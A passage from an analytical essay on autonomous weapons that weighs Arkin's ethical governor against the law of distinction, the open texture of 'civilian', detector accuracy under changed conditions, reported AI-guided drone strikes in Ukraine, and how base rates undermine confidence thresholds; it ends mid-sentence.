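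The 95% is an average over all images, so if civilian buses made up 2% of what a weapon encountered, its lists could omit "civilian bus" every time one appeared and still reach 95%. An enemy can also change what the weapon encounters, which violates the assumption that conditions match those in calibration.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) account for changing conditions by collecting runs in the new environment and calculating the probability that their original model still covers it. The guarantee therefore weakens as conditions drift. A weapon would need correctly labelled data from the battlefield before anyone could rely on it there.

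### The case for keeping rules and perception separate

Defenders of the governor can accept this and still argue that separating rules from perception is good engineering. Suppose the weapon has destroyed the buses. The governor's records show that it received the assertion "enemy convoy", that the obligation was true and that no prohibition was true. Investigators can conclude that the classifier failed and the rules worked. If a single neural network had turned camera images directly into a decision to fire, investigators would find it much harder to tell whether it had mistaken the buses for trucks or had never learned to spare buses.

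Dennis and colleagues similarly argued in 2013 that, after an accident or near miss, an autonomous system should be able to explain its choices in terms of the information and goals it had. Farrell and colleagues add that tracing faults matters for legal claims and liability.

Separating the classifier from the rule checker also lets engineers install a better classifier without proving the rule checker correct again, as long as the new classifier produces the same kinds of assertion. Lawyers can revise a rule without retraining anything. Arkin and colleagues plan to measure target sensing, context reasoning and engagement reasoning separately in their tests.

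This seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer a governor to a single opaque network, but the argument is weaker for missed objects. Investigators can find the false statement in the records of the attack on the buses, but the records of the attack beside the hospital contain no mention of a hospital. Investigators would need a map, a witness or a visit to the site to discover that error. Traceability also helps only with later attacks, and only if somebody investigates the earlier ones.

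The same problem can arise in any AI agent whose rules refer to the world. Scarbro and colleagues' model covers any agent with a finite set of states that repeatedly observes, estimates its situation, chooses and acts. An AI agent that manages a company's files might apply the rule "never delete customer records" without fail and still delete them because it had labelled the folder as test data.

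## Legal terms such as "civilian" and the categories a classifier can learn

Neither engineers nor lawyers can fully specify which images show a civilian. Like most terms, the legal term "civilian" leaves some cases undecided until they arise. In many other cases the law gives an answer, but the answer depends on facts that a camera cannot record.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. A term has open texture if a case could arise in which neither the facts nor people's past use of the term would settle whether it applies. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his examples. In one, someone sees a cat in the next room, but the animal later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" does not settle whether to call it an extraordinary cat or a new species. Waismann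 thought the same could happen with "gold" if a substance passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation.

Vagueness differs from open texture. People can make a vague term like "tall" precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. No agreement removes open texture altogether, because nobody can list the cases that nobody has thought of.

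*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) notes that Waismann attributed open texture to most empirical concepts, not all, and that H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy in 1961. Hart's example was a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule clearly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but Hart asked whether it also covers a toy car with an electric motor. The council that wrote the rule was thinking of traffic and wanted peace and quiet. It never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in driving a toy, so its intentions don't settle the question. A dictionary doesn't settle it either, so the park keeper has to decide.

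Suppose the council then defines a vehicle as anything with a motor that can carry a person. The definition leaves out the toy car but covers electric wheelchairs, which the council presumably never meant to ban, so somebody again has to decide whether the rule applies. Lon Fuller, who debated the rule with Hart, imagined residents who want to mount a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it would not disturb anyone's peace.

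If a camera and a classifier replaced the park keeper, the classifier would probably label the truck "vehicle" with a high confidence score. That score would reflect how much the truck resembles the vehicles in the training images, not whether the rule should apply to a memorial.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not satisfactorily separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. Both kinds of problem arise in war. Whether a man on a roof with a phone is a lookout has a true answer, which he knows even if an observer does not. But if a phone automatically reports the sound of drones to an air-defence network, whether its owner is taking part in the fighting may have no answer until lawyers agree on one. Most hard cases in targeting are like the man on the roof, so open texture explains only some of the difficulty.

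### Who counts as a civilian

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I defines a civilian by what the person is not. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) explains that in a war between states, a civilian is anyone who is neither a member of a party's armed forces nor part of a levée en masse, in which inhabitants spontaneously take up arms against an invader.

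Membership of a regular army depends on domestic law. A soldier remains a soldier when he is asleep or out of uniform. He becomes a civilian again when he leaves the service and returns to civilian life, though he may look the same as he did the day before. A designer can collect pictures of soldiers in uniform, but "civilian" covers everybody else, including farmers, bank robbers and workers in ammunition factories.

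Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. According to Melzer, the same presumption applies to doubt about whether a civilian's conduct amounts to taking part in the fighting, and about whether someone has joined an armed group. The standard, unlike that of a criminal trial, depends on the certainty an attacker can reasonably reach, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause.

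The law therefore contains no number that a designer could use as Arkin's threshold, τ. Whoever sets τ has to make the judgement in advance for every encounter on the mission.

A low confidence score also differs from legal doubt. Suppose a classifier labels a man "carrying a rifle" with a score of 0.99. The score indicates near certainty about the rifle, but a soldier who knows the district might seriously doubt that the man is a fighter. A governor that only compares the score with the threshold τ would not apply the presumption of civilian status.

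### Direct participation and military objectives

Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, a phrase the treaties do not define. Melzer proposes three tests, all of which an act must meet:

- **Harm.** The act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- **Direct causation.** The act brings about the harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does.
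- **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict by causing that harm to another.

A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly meets all three criteria for direct participation in hostilities, but one who drives the same load from a factory to a port does not. The second driver's truck is still a lawful target, but an attacker must count his probable death as civilian harm. An attacker therefore needs separate labels for the truck and the driver, and the driver's label depends on the load's destination and purpose.

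Purpose can matter even more. Refugees who fill a road can hold up an army for hours and remain protected, because they are only trying to get away. Villagers who fill the same road to help insurgents escape may be taking a direct part in hostilities, though the two crowds could look the same from the air.

A person's legal protection can also change over time. A civilian who takes part in occasional fighting regains protection after each hostile act, which lawyers call the "revolving door". Members of an organised armed group lose protection for as long as they have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. The US Department of Defense rejects the revolving door in its *Law of War Manual*. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the manual with the ICRC's approach.

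Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war who took part in the ICRC's project, withdrew his name after reading the final draft. He objected, among other things, to how the guidance treats armed groups that fight in a war between states without "belonging to" either side. It classes their members as civilians, so the state they are fighting may attack them only while they are taking part in the fighting. Schmitt argues that targeting should depend on whom a group fights against.

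Schmitt would consider a member of such a group asleep in a barracks a lawful target. Under the guidance, the man is a civilian unless the group's violence is serious enough to create a separate armed conflict with its own rules. That exception narrows the practical gap between the two views, but he can still have a different status under each, even if both sides agree on every fact. If an army used pictures of him to train a classifier, the label would therefore depend on which legal view the army followed. The experts also disagreed about people who build improvised bombs. Some thought building them could count as preparing a specific attack, while others compared it to working in an arms factory.

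"Military objective" raises the same difficulty for objects. Article 52 limits the term to objects that help one side's military action through their nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising them must also give the attacker a definite advantage at the time. A tank usually qualifies by its nature, which a classifier can learn from its shape. A bridge may qualify because of its location, and a school may qualify because soldiers are using it. A hotel may qualify because an army plans to move its headquarters there, before anything about the building has changed.

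### Visible categories as substitutes for legal ones

A classifier trained on images learns visible categories such as "person", "rifle" and "truck". A designer who wants to connect these with the law has to use them as proxies for legal terms, for example by treating "person with a rifle" as "combatant".

In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that a machine doing the work of the American drones in Afghanistan would have to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Better sensors and more training data can reduce such errors. But in many places at war, men carry weapons as a matter of honour, so a machine that recognised every rifle correctly would still label some civilians as combatants. Sparrow adds that decommissioned tanks may stand in playgrounds for children to climb on, and that peacekeepers or neutral troops may be present among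 lawful targets. He concludes that whether someone is a combatant depends on context, which is often political.

The Israeli Harpy, already in service, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds something to attack. It detects radar signals, checks them against a database and dives on any radar that the database does not list as friendly. Sharkey objects that the Harpy cannot tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

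His example leaves open whose radar it is. If it is civilian, the Harpy has misclassified a protected object as a lawful target. If the enemy's army put it there, the radar is probably a lawful target, but the Harpy has no category for the school underneath, so better radar recognition would not protect the children.

### Could anyone write the definition down?

Sharkey argues that a computer can carry out only fully specified procedures, and that the law does not define "civilian" in a way a programmer could translate into code. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 rely on common sense, and Additional Protocol I defines civilians only by exclusion.

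The objection that "civilian" lacks a definition precise enough to program applies more strongly to hand-written programs than to learned ones. People can train a program to recognise cats without defining "cat", because they can label the example pictures without a definition. But to label pictures of civilians, they would need to know things the pictures do not show, such as whether a man has left the army. If they labelled the pictures by clothing instead, the classifier would learn to recognise clothing rather than civilian status.

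In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting on autonomous weapons, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016) argues that military rules always need interpretation in a particular situation. The people who write them leave them somewhat open on purpose, because they cannot know the exact conditions of combat and expect trained soldiers to fill the gaps. Soldiers do this using "situational awareness", an understanding of everything around them that matters, including the politics and culture of the place. A machine's designers, by contrast, must state unambiguously the conditions under which each action follows.

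Suchman borrows a distinction between correct and reliable software from the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the American plan for a missile shield in the 1980s. Software is correct if it does what its specification requires, which simulations can test. It is reliable only if it can also determine whether the conditions in the specification hold, and Suchman thinks only repeated, realistic trials could show this. She thinks such trials are impossible for complex and deadly weapons, and that opponents will also work hard to defeat any assumption the designers make.

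Suchman anticipates the reply that a machine could learn the conditions from data. She says learning programs still depend on data in a format that someone has specified, whereas a soldier may notice anything. This argument has weakened since 2016, now that AI systems can take in images, maps and written reports together and use context far more flexibly than the systems she was considering. Her point about missing information still holds, because even a flexible system cannot use a fact that none of its sources contain.

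### Three reasons a legal label can be wrong

Even if a classifier recognises every object correctly, the legal label can still be wrong, and the remedy depends on why.

Sometimes designers choose the wrong category. "Armed" is a poor substitute for "combatant" where civilians customarily carry rifles, and "tank" is a poor substitute for "military objective" in a town with a memorial tank in its playground. Designers could use a narrower category, such as "person firing at our soldiers", or give the system a list of memorial tanks in the area.

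In other cases, the legal category has no visible mark, so choosing a different visible category would not help. A man standing on a corner with a phone may be watching for soldiers or waiting for a friend. An intercepted call might show which, but the governor's label would then depend on the judgement of the people who interpreted the call instead of the camera's data.

A correct label can also become false before the weapon strikes, for example if a fighter drops his rifle and raises his hands, or if a farmer who joined an ambush hides his gun and goes back to his field. Arkin's governor checks the labels again each time the controller proposes an action, which would catch some of these changes, but not a surrender after the aircraft has released its bomb.

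### The object-recognition reply

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood accepts that a machine will probably be unable to tell fighters without uniforms from civilians when no one is fighting. He denies that this counts against autonomous weapons in general, because in many wars nobody needs a machine to make this distinction.

When the armies of two states fight each other, much of the effort goes into destroying equipment. The law usually permits an attack on a tank, fighter jet, bunker or ammunition depot, so the weapon has to determine whether an object is one of these. Each kind of equipment has a signature that a sensor can detect. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radio emissions, and some anti-tank weapons find armoured vehicles by radar. Designers can combine cameras with radar, sound and heat sensors so that one checks another. To identify soldiers in uniform,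 the weapon has to recognise clothing about as well as a person in the same position would, and Wood says machines already can.

Wood also answers the claim that a machine would have to read minds to know whether a soldier is surrendering. Under Article 41, the soldier has to make that intention clear. A machine can detect the recognised signals, such as laying down arms and raising the hands, and Wood reports that some existing weapons already can. The signals also come with acts that leave the soldier unable to do harm.

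His third argument is that the law regulates attacks, not weapons. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants falls on the people who use a rifle, grenade or artillery shell, not on the weapon itself, which cannot do so. Some anti-tank weapons, for instance, may mistake heavy construction vehicles for tanks. In Wood's view, such a weapon is unlawful for some attacks but not for others, depending on how many of these vehicles are nearby, how important the enemy's armour is and whether a more discriminating weapon is available.

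This seems right for purpose-built military equipment, where the visible category nearly matches the legal one and a commander can foresee most of the exceptions. The argument about surrender is also a good answer to critics who think the law requires mind-reading, although it doesn't cover an unconscious soldier, who cannot signal. The point about uses rebuts the argument from distinction for a general ban. It gives less support to the ethical governor, because it makes the protection of civilians depend on the commander's knowledge of what else is in the area.

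### Insurgencies and cities

Even wars between states do not always stay within these limits. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount rapid assaults. The law requires them to mark such vehicles, but a classifier's recognition of a civilian model of truck is very weak evidence of who is inside.

Sparrow points out that to judge proportionality in a city, a weapon has to recognise its target and also find and count unarmed people, including children, while its sensor moves through cluttered surroundings and changing light. A system that recognises tanks perfectly may do this badly.

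Wood's rule for insurgencies is to hold fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting. Applying it mostly means determining whether a person is armed and, if so, whether he is using the weapon in a way that makes him a lawful target, such as pointing it at friendly soldiers. Wood argues that object recognition can handle both questions. Lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone and people who carry supplies would mostly escape attack, since their part in the fighting is hard to see. The rule therefore errs toward sparing people, a military disadvantage that Wood accepts.

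He thinks this rule is unlikely to lead to attacks on protected people. The exceptions are probably few, but they are serious. According to Melzer, civilians who use necessary and proportionate force against soldiers who are looting, raping or murdering are not taking a direct part in hostilities, because they are defending themselves rather than supporting a party to the war. A drone would record a man without a uniform shooting at friendly soldiers, and the rule would allow it to kill him. Police shooting at bank robbers could also look like fighters if the drone does not recognise them as police.

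The rule also has to define when a person stops taking part in the fighting. Under the ICRC's guidance, participation includes the journey back from an operation and ends when the person has separated from it, for instance by hiding his weapon and turning to something else. If a drone loses sight of a gunman in an alley and then detects an unarmed man of the same build, the man may be someone else or may no longer be a lawful target. Article 50 would require the drone to hold fire if that doubt remained.

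Wood replies that human soldiers are no better at telling who is who when nobody is shooting. This is fair when they are watching from a distance, but soldiers on the ground can sometimes question, search or arrest a man. Melzer gives the example of a civilian in a restaurant using a phone to pass targeting information to an attacking air force. If the side under attack firmly controls the area, its forces may be able to capture him without extra risk. The experts disagreed sharply about whether the law ever requires capture. Soldiers who are present at least have that option, whereas an armed drone can usually only fire or wait.

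Sparrow, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons on other grounds, agrees with much of the reply. He thinks confining the weapons to narrow settings may make discrimination much easier, and that the objections about discrimination do not show that the weapons are inherently incapable of it. But he expects that using them against insurgents, or infantry in cities, will not be ethical for the foreseeable future. Wood would leave even those cases to the commander, and he thinks a very limited weapon could be permissible if failing the mission risked a strategic disaster.

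## How learned target recognition works and how it has performed

Wood's defence of autonomous weapons depends on object recognition, which engineers can measure. Researchers have recently tested recognition programs on images of military vehicles and on images taken from drones. The programs do well when the test images resemble their training images and much worse when they don't.

### Training a detector

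Most of these programs are detectors, classifiers that also locate objects in an image. To train one, people draw a box around every vehicle or person in thousands of images and give each box a class. The detector is a neural network, whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. For each training image, the network produces its own boxes and classes. The training software measures how far these are from the human labels and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the difference.

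Engineers rarely train a recognition network from scratch. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, took a network already trained on large image collections and trained it further on their own aerial images, going through the set 20 times. They flipped some images left to right and changed the brightness of others so that the network would not learn to depend on direction or brightness.

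Given a new image, the detector returns a list of detections, each with a box, a class and a score, for example "these 40 by 20 pixels, vehicle, 0.91". The software drops detections that score below the threshold and passes on the rest. Engineers call a detector calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 91% of detections scored 0.91 are correct, but this is not guaranteed.

The list can contain only classes that the designers chose before training. Eker and colleagues merged all vehicles into one class, so their detector could not distinguish an ambulance from an army truck, however well it worked. The list also omits any object that the detector misses.

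Researchers usually grade detectors by average precision (AP), on a scale from 0 to 100. A detector's box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold lets it find more objects but also lets in more false alarms, and AP averages the share of correct boxes over that trade-off. A stricter version also averages over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%. AP is mainly useful for comparing detectors or test conditions, and an AP of 30 does not mean that the detector finds 30% of the objects.

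### What each sensor records

An ordinary camera records colour and shape, but it needs light and a clear view. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists bad weather, smoke, camouflage and partly hidden objects among the conditions that often occur in military operations and can degrade recognition.

A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off. It works at night and can reveal a camouflaged vehicle, but it does not record colour. The image also depends on things other than the type of object, such as whether an engine has been running, how well the material holds heat and what the weather was like earlier. A road can appear hotter than the cars on it in one image and colder in another. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) describes how a detector can abruptly lose a target that is still in view when the camera automatically adjusts its contrast.

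Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects, and works at night and through cloud. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the image records only how strongly each spot reflects the signal, without colour or a complete outline. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, surrounded by the textured echo of the ground, called clutter. The pattern changes with the depression angle, the angle at which the radar points down at the scene.

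### Learning from the background: the MSTAR radar images

Sandia National Laboratory collected the MSTAR images in the 1990s, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released them. They became the main benchmark for recognising vehicles by radar. The standard set covers ten vehicles, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, a military truck and a D7 bulldozer. In the standard test, networks train on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and then identify the vehicles in images taken at 15°. Networks now identify about 99% of them correctly.

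Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on the same images after setting the central 96 by 96 pixels of each to zero, which removed the vehicle and left only a frame of grassland 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR because the ground was the same in the training and test images, and they warned against drawing conclusions about real conditions.

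Because of how the images were collected, the ground can help a network identify the vehicle. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists three of the ten vehicles, all armoured troop carriers, under one collection and scene and the other seven under another. A network that can tell the two places apart can therefore narrow the choice. Li and colleagues found a finer cue in the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground, which varied between classes but was nearly the same for each class in the training and test images. All the sites were flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the plants change the echo. Other cues may exist, but the collection details that might explain them are not public.

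Li and colleagues also measured how much the background contributed to correct answers. They used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Across eight networks, the background's share was between 27% and 50%.

Networks can learn to recognise vehicles without their surroundings. Shaya trained one on images with everything but the vehicles blanked out, and it scored 98.5%. But a network trained on whole images can also learn to use the background. Shaya recounts an experiment in which Belloni and colleagues tested such a network on images with the ground removed, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. The unfamiliar blank area may have caused part of that fall, but the result still suggests that the network relied heavily on the ground. A weapon using such a network might label a vehicle "T-72" partly because of the field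 it was standing in, and a 99% test score would not reveal this.

### Accuracy outside the training conditions

A cue like the MSTAR grass fails when conditions change. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a classifier trained on and those it meets in use. A change in background is one source. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) also lists new road layouts, vehicle types, lighting, camera angles and image resolution.

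Shaya measured the effect with ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar dataset covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The network was trained on images from sandstone and bare soil, then tested on identifying vehicles in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

| Part of the image the network received | Accuracy on new images from the training scenes | Accuracy in the new scenes |
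|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In the new scenes, the network did better without the background, which had become misleading. But it still misidentified more than two-thirds of the vehicles when given only the vehicle, so the background explains only part of the drop. A second network, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 16.8% on whole images in the new scenes. These figures probably overstate how badly a network would do with a broad label such as "truck", because they count confusing two models of van as an error, which would not matter to a governor.

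Accuracy also depends on the depression angle. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy was 83–89% at the angle the network trained on. At other angles, it averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and of 10 other types only at an angle 45° away. The network identified those 10 correctly in 9.0% of cases, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle type had training images at the test angle. It labelled 89.5% of the images of those 10 as one of the other 30 types, instead of marking them as unrecognised. If an army had radar images of enemy trucks from every angle but of farm trucks from only a few, its classifier might well label a farm truck as an enemy one.

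Shaya suggests that the system refer an image to a human analyst when its angle is too far from that of the nearest training image. The system can do this because the operator always knows the angle. A weapon with no operator could hold fire instead. No comparable number measures how much a new town differs from the towns in the training images.

Eker and colleagues found a similar pattern in thermal images from drones. They trained a detector on three collections of images, mostly taken from heights of 80 to 120 metres, and tested it on two others. One of these, Kust4K, has a similar viewpoint to the training images, but the drones in the other, VTUAV, flew at only 5 to 20 metres. The scores use the stricter version of AP.

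| Test images | Training on the three original collections | After adding real infrared images from the tested collection |
|---|---|---|
| The three original collections | 63.3 | Up to 63.8 |
| Kust4K | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| VTUAV | 25.6 | 52.3 |

Roughly a thousand labelled images from VTUAV were enough to double the score there. Eker and colleagues also tried to recover the lost performance without any real infrared images from the new setting. They used image-generating AI to turn ordinary photographs from VTUAV into artificial infrared images, which raised the score to 41.6 when combined with greyscale copies of the photographs. This is encouraging for anyone who can photograph an area before the weapon goes there. Other AI-generated images made performance worse because the software sometimes moved the vehicles, so the human-drawn boxes no longer matched their positions.

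The share of false detections can rise even more sharply than AP falls. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* reports that, on one collection of thermal drone images, 3% of detections were false when the detector had trained on that collection and 76% when it had trained on others. The detectors also repeatedly labelled aircraft as drones, which is a dangerous mistake for an air-defence system.

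The most realistic military test comes from a group of European defence companies and research institutes. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) compares eight families of freely available detectors on video from a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. The video shows people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles, some partly hidden by trees or rain. The data set is private, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it beforehand.

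The best detector scored 29.3 on the more lenient version of average precision. On the stricter version, no detector reached 10 for small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels) seen from the air. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results from the air but worsened them from the ground. One detector's score, for example, rose from 17.5 to 27.1 from the air and fell from 26.9 to 18.9 from the ground.

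These detectors had trained on civilian images, so the test is weak evidence of how well a system trained on an army's own data would do. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. Some harmless errors, such as a box that left out the barrel of a tank, also lowered AP. But the test was easy in the respect that matters most here. It put tanks and buses in the same class, so a detector could have scored 100 without being able to tell them apart.

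### Recognition in the war in Ukraine

Accounts from the war describe what the software can do but give little information about its errors. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the range at which drones recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. The software needs a constant supply of new field data to stay accurate, which fits the results of Eker and colleagues. A longer range is not evidence of fewer wrong labels, since a detector that finds more targets can also mistake more tractors for targets.

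Most of this software locks on to a target that a person has already chosen, but some of it selects targets itself. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes one such case, the V2U, a Russian drone with no equipment for communicating with an operator. Two others, one Ukrainian and one Russian, became public in 2026.

#### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of the report, *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the drones cut their communications link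 and searched for targets with onboard AI.

The account of the test comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He told reporters that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and its official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

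If his account is right, the drones had to find people and vehicles but did not have to decide whether they were lawful targets. Any protection for civilians came from the choice of area, where the people who launched the drones expected only enemy soldiers. The test therefore gives no evidence about how well software distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Nobody could watch what the drones detected, so a wrong label would have left no video.

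#### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, where its software was supposed to select the target on its own. The software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks.

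Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found cameras in the drones' wreckage but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. According to Ukrainian officials, the computer in the drone that struck the city held images of the terrain, which would have helped the drone stay on course, and code showing what kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

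The lack of an antenna suggests that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot or object recognition. The claim that the software selected targets depends mainly on the Ukrainian experts' description of the code. The reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

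The drone reportedly failed to get around a building, hit it and exploded short of the propane tanks. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software mistook a person or a building for a propane tank, so the deaths do not demonstrate a classification error. The software may have identified the tanks correctly, or it may never have had them in view.

The propane tanks at the petrol station may not have been a lawful target. Article 52 would allow an attack on them only if they helped the other side's military action, for instance by supplying an army. The reports do not mention any military use of the station, and a camera can recognise a propane tank by its shape but cannot show who uses the gas. If the station was purely civilian, better recognition would have made an attack on a civilian object more likely to succeed. Even if the station supplied soldiers, the attacker would have had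 to weigh the danger to people nearby.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that cases like this leave a gap in accountability because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He has a point about the deaths, which the operators may not have foreseen in that form, but it applies less well to the choice of target. According to The Insider, people chose that petrol station before launch and could have checked who used it. If so, the duty to verify the target fell on them, whatever the software did in the last few seconds.

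### Vehicles, people and status

Vehicles are the best-measured targets. They are rigid, and each type has a fairly stable shape, though the radar and infrared results show how much its appearance can change with angle, scene and temperature. Similar military vehicles are harder to tell apart. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tests seven vehicle types under camouflage. Six of the types share features such as a barrel, turret, hull and tracks. These six include the American M1A2 and the Russian T-90, so confusing them could mean firing on an ally. Training data are also scarce. That study had 24 training images for each type, and *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) had 16.

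People are difficult to detect mainly when they appear small, and they are not always harder to detect than vehicles. In the tests by Liezenga and colleagues, detecting people who appeared large in the image was the only task on which any detector scored above 60 on the stricter measure, probably because civilian training sets contain so many people. Every detector did worst on small objects seen from the air, where a person may cover only a few pixels. A weapon that has to count bystanders before an attack depends on this kind of detection.

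A person's status is the hardest of the three, and these evaluations do not test it. Liezenga and colleagues used only one human class, "person", and they note that an operator would still have to judge how much of a threat a detected person or vehicle posed. Test images would raise the same labelling problem as training images, because pictures alone do not show who is a civilian. Evaluators who solved that problem would then have to repeat the test in a place and season missing from the training data.

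## Confidence scores, thresholds and base rates

Arkin's governor accepts a label if its confidence score, λ, is at least the threshold, τ. This test protects civilians only if λ is close to the probability that the label is true for the people or vehicles the weapon is observing. If it is, and τ is 0.95, at most about 1 in 20 of the people accepted as combatants are civilians. If it isn't, the proportion may be far higher at the same τ.

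### The base rate

Suppose a detector flags 95% of the combatants it observes and mislabels 2% of the civilians. One weapon uses it over a village where 10 of 1,000 people are combatants, and another uses it over a stretch of front where 500 of 1,000 are. These are the average results:

| | Village | Front |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 9.5 of 10 | 475 of 500 |
| Civilians flagged | 19.8 of 990 | 10 of 500 |
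| Share of flagged people who are combatants | 32% | 98% |

The detector has the same error rates in both places. In the village, most of the people it flags are civilians because 2% of the many civilians there is more people than 95% of the few combatants.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation, which is simplest in odds. If the probability of something is p, its odds are p/(1 − p).

odds after the label = odds before the label × (0.95 / 0.02)

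The ratio in brackets, 47.5, measures how strong the label is as evidence. In the village, the odds that a person is a combatant start at 1 to 99, and the label raises them to 47.5 to 99, a probability of 32%. At the front, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 47.5 to 1, a probability of 98%.

The share of civilians who get the wrong label (2%) is easy to confuse with the share of flagged villagers who are civilians (68%). *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), a legal study of software that proposes targets to human operators, uses "rate of false positives" for both. A commander told that a system has a 2% false-positive rate needs to ask which quantity is meant.

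Base rates in war can be extreme. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board count from the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A classifier that recognised all nine missiles and mislabelled one sortie in 1,000 as a missile would have flagged 9 missiles and 41 aircraft.

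A commander can sometimes improve the base rate without changing the detector. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it observed 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, it would attack about 10 of each. Trumbull suggests sending it at night and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from schools. The drone would still confuse buses with armoured vehicles, but it would encounter few buses, and those would probably be empty.

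### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Most detectors output a score that also depends on a base rate, usually the one in the training images. When one class is rare, engineers often duplicate or discard examples to train on roughly equal numbers of each class.

The computer scientist Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to convert a probability that is correct at one base rate, b, into one that is correct at another, b′. In odds, the conversion is:

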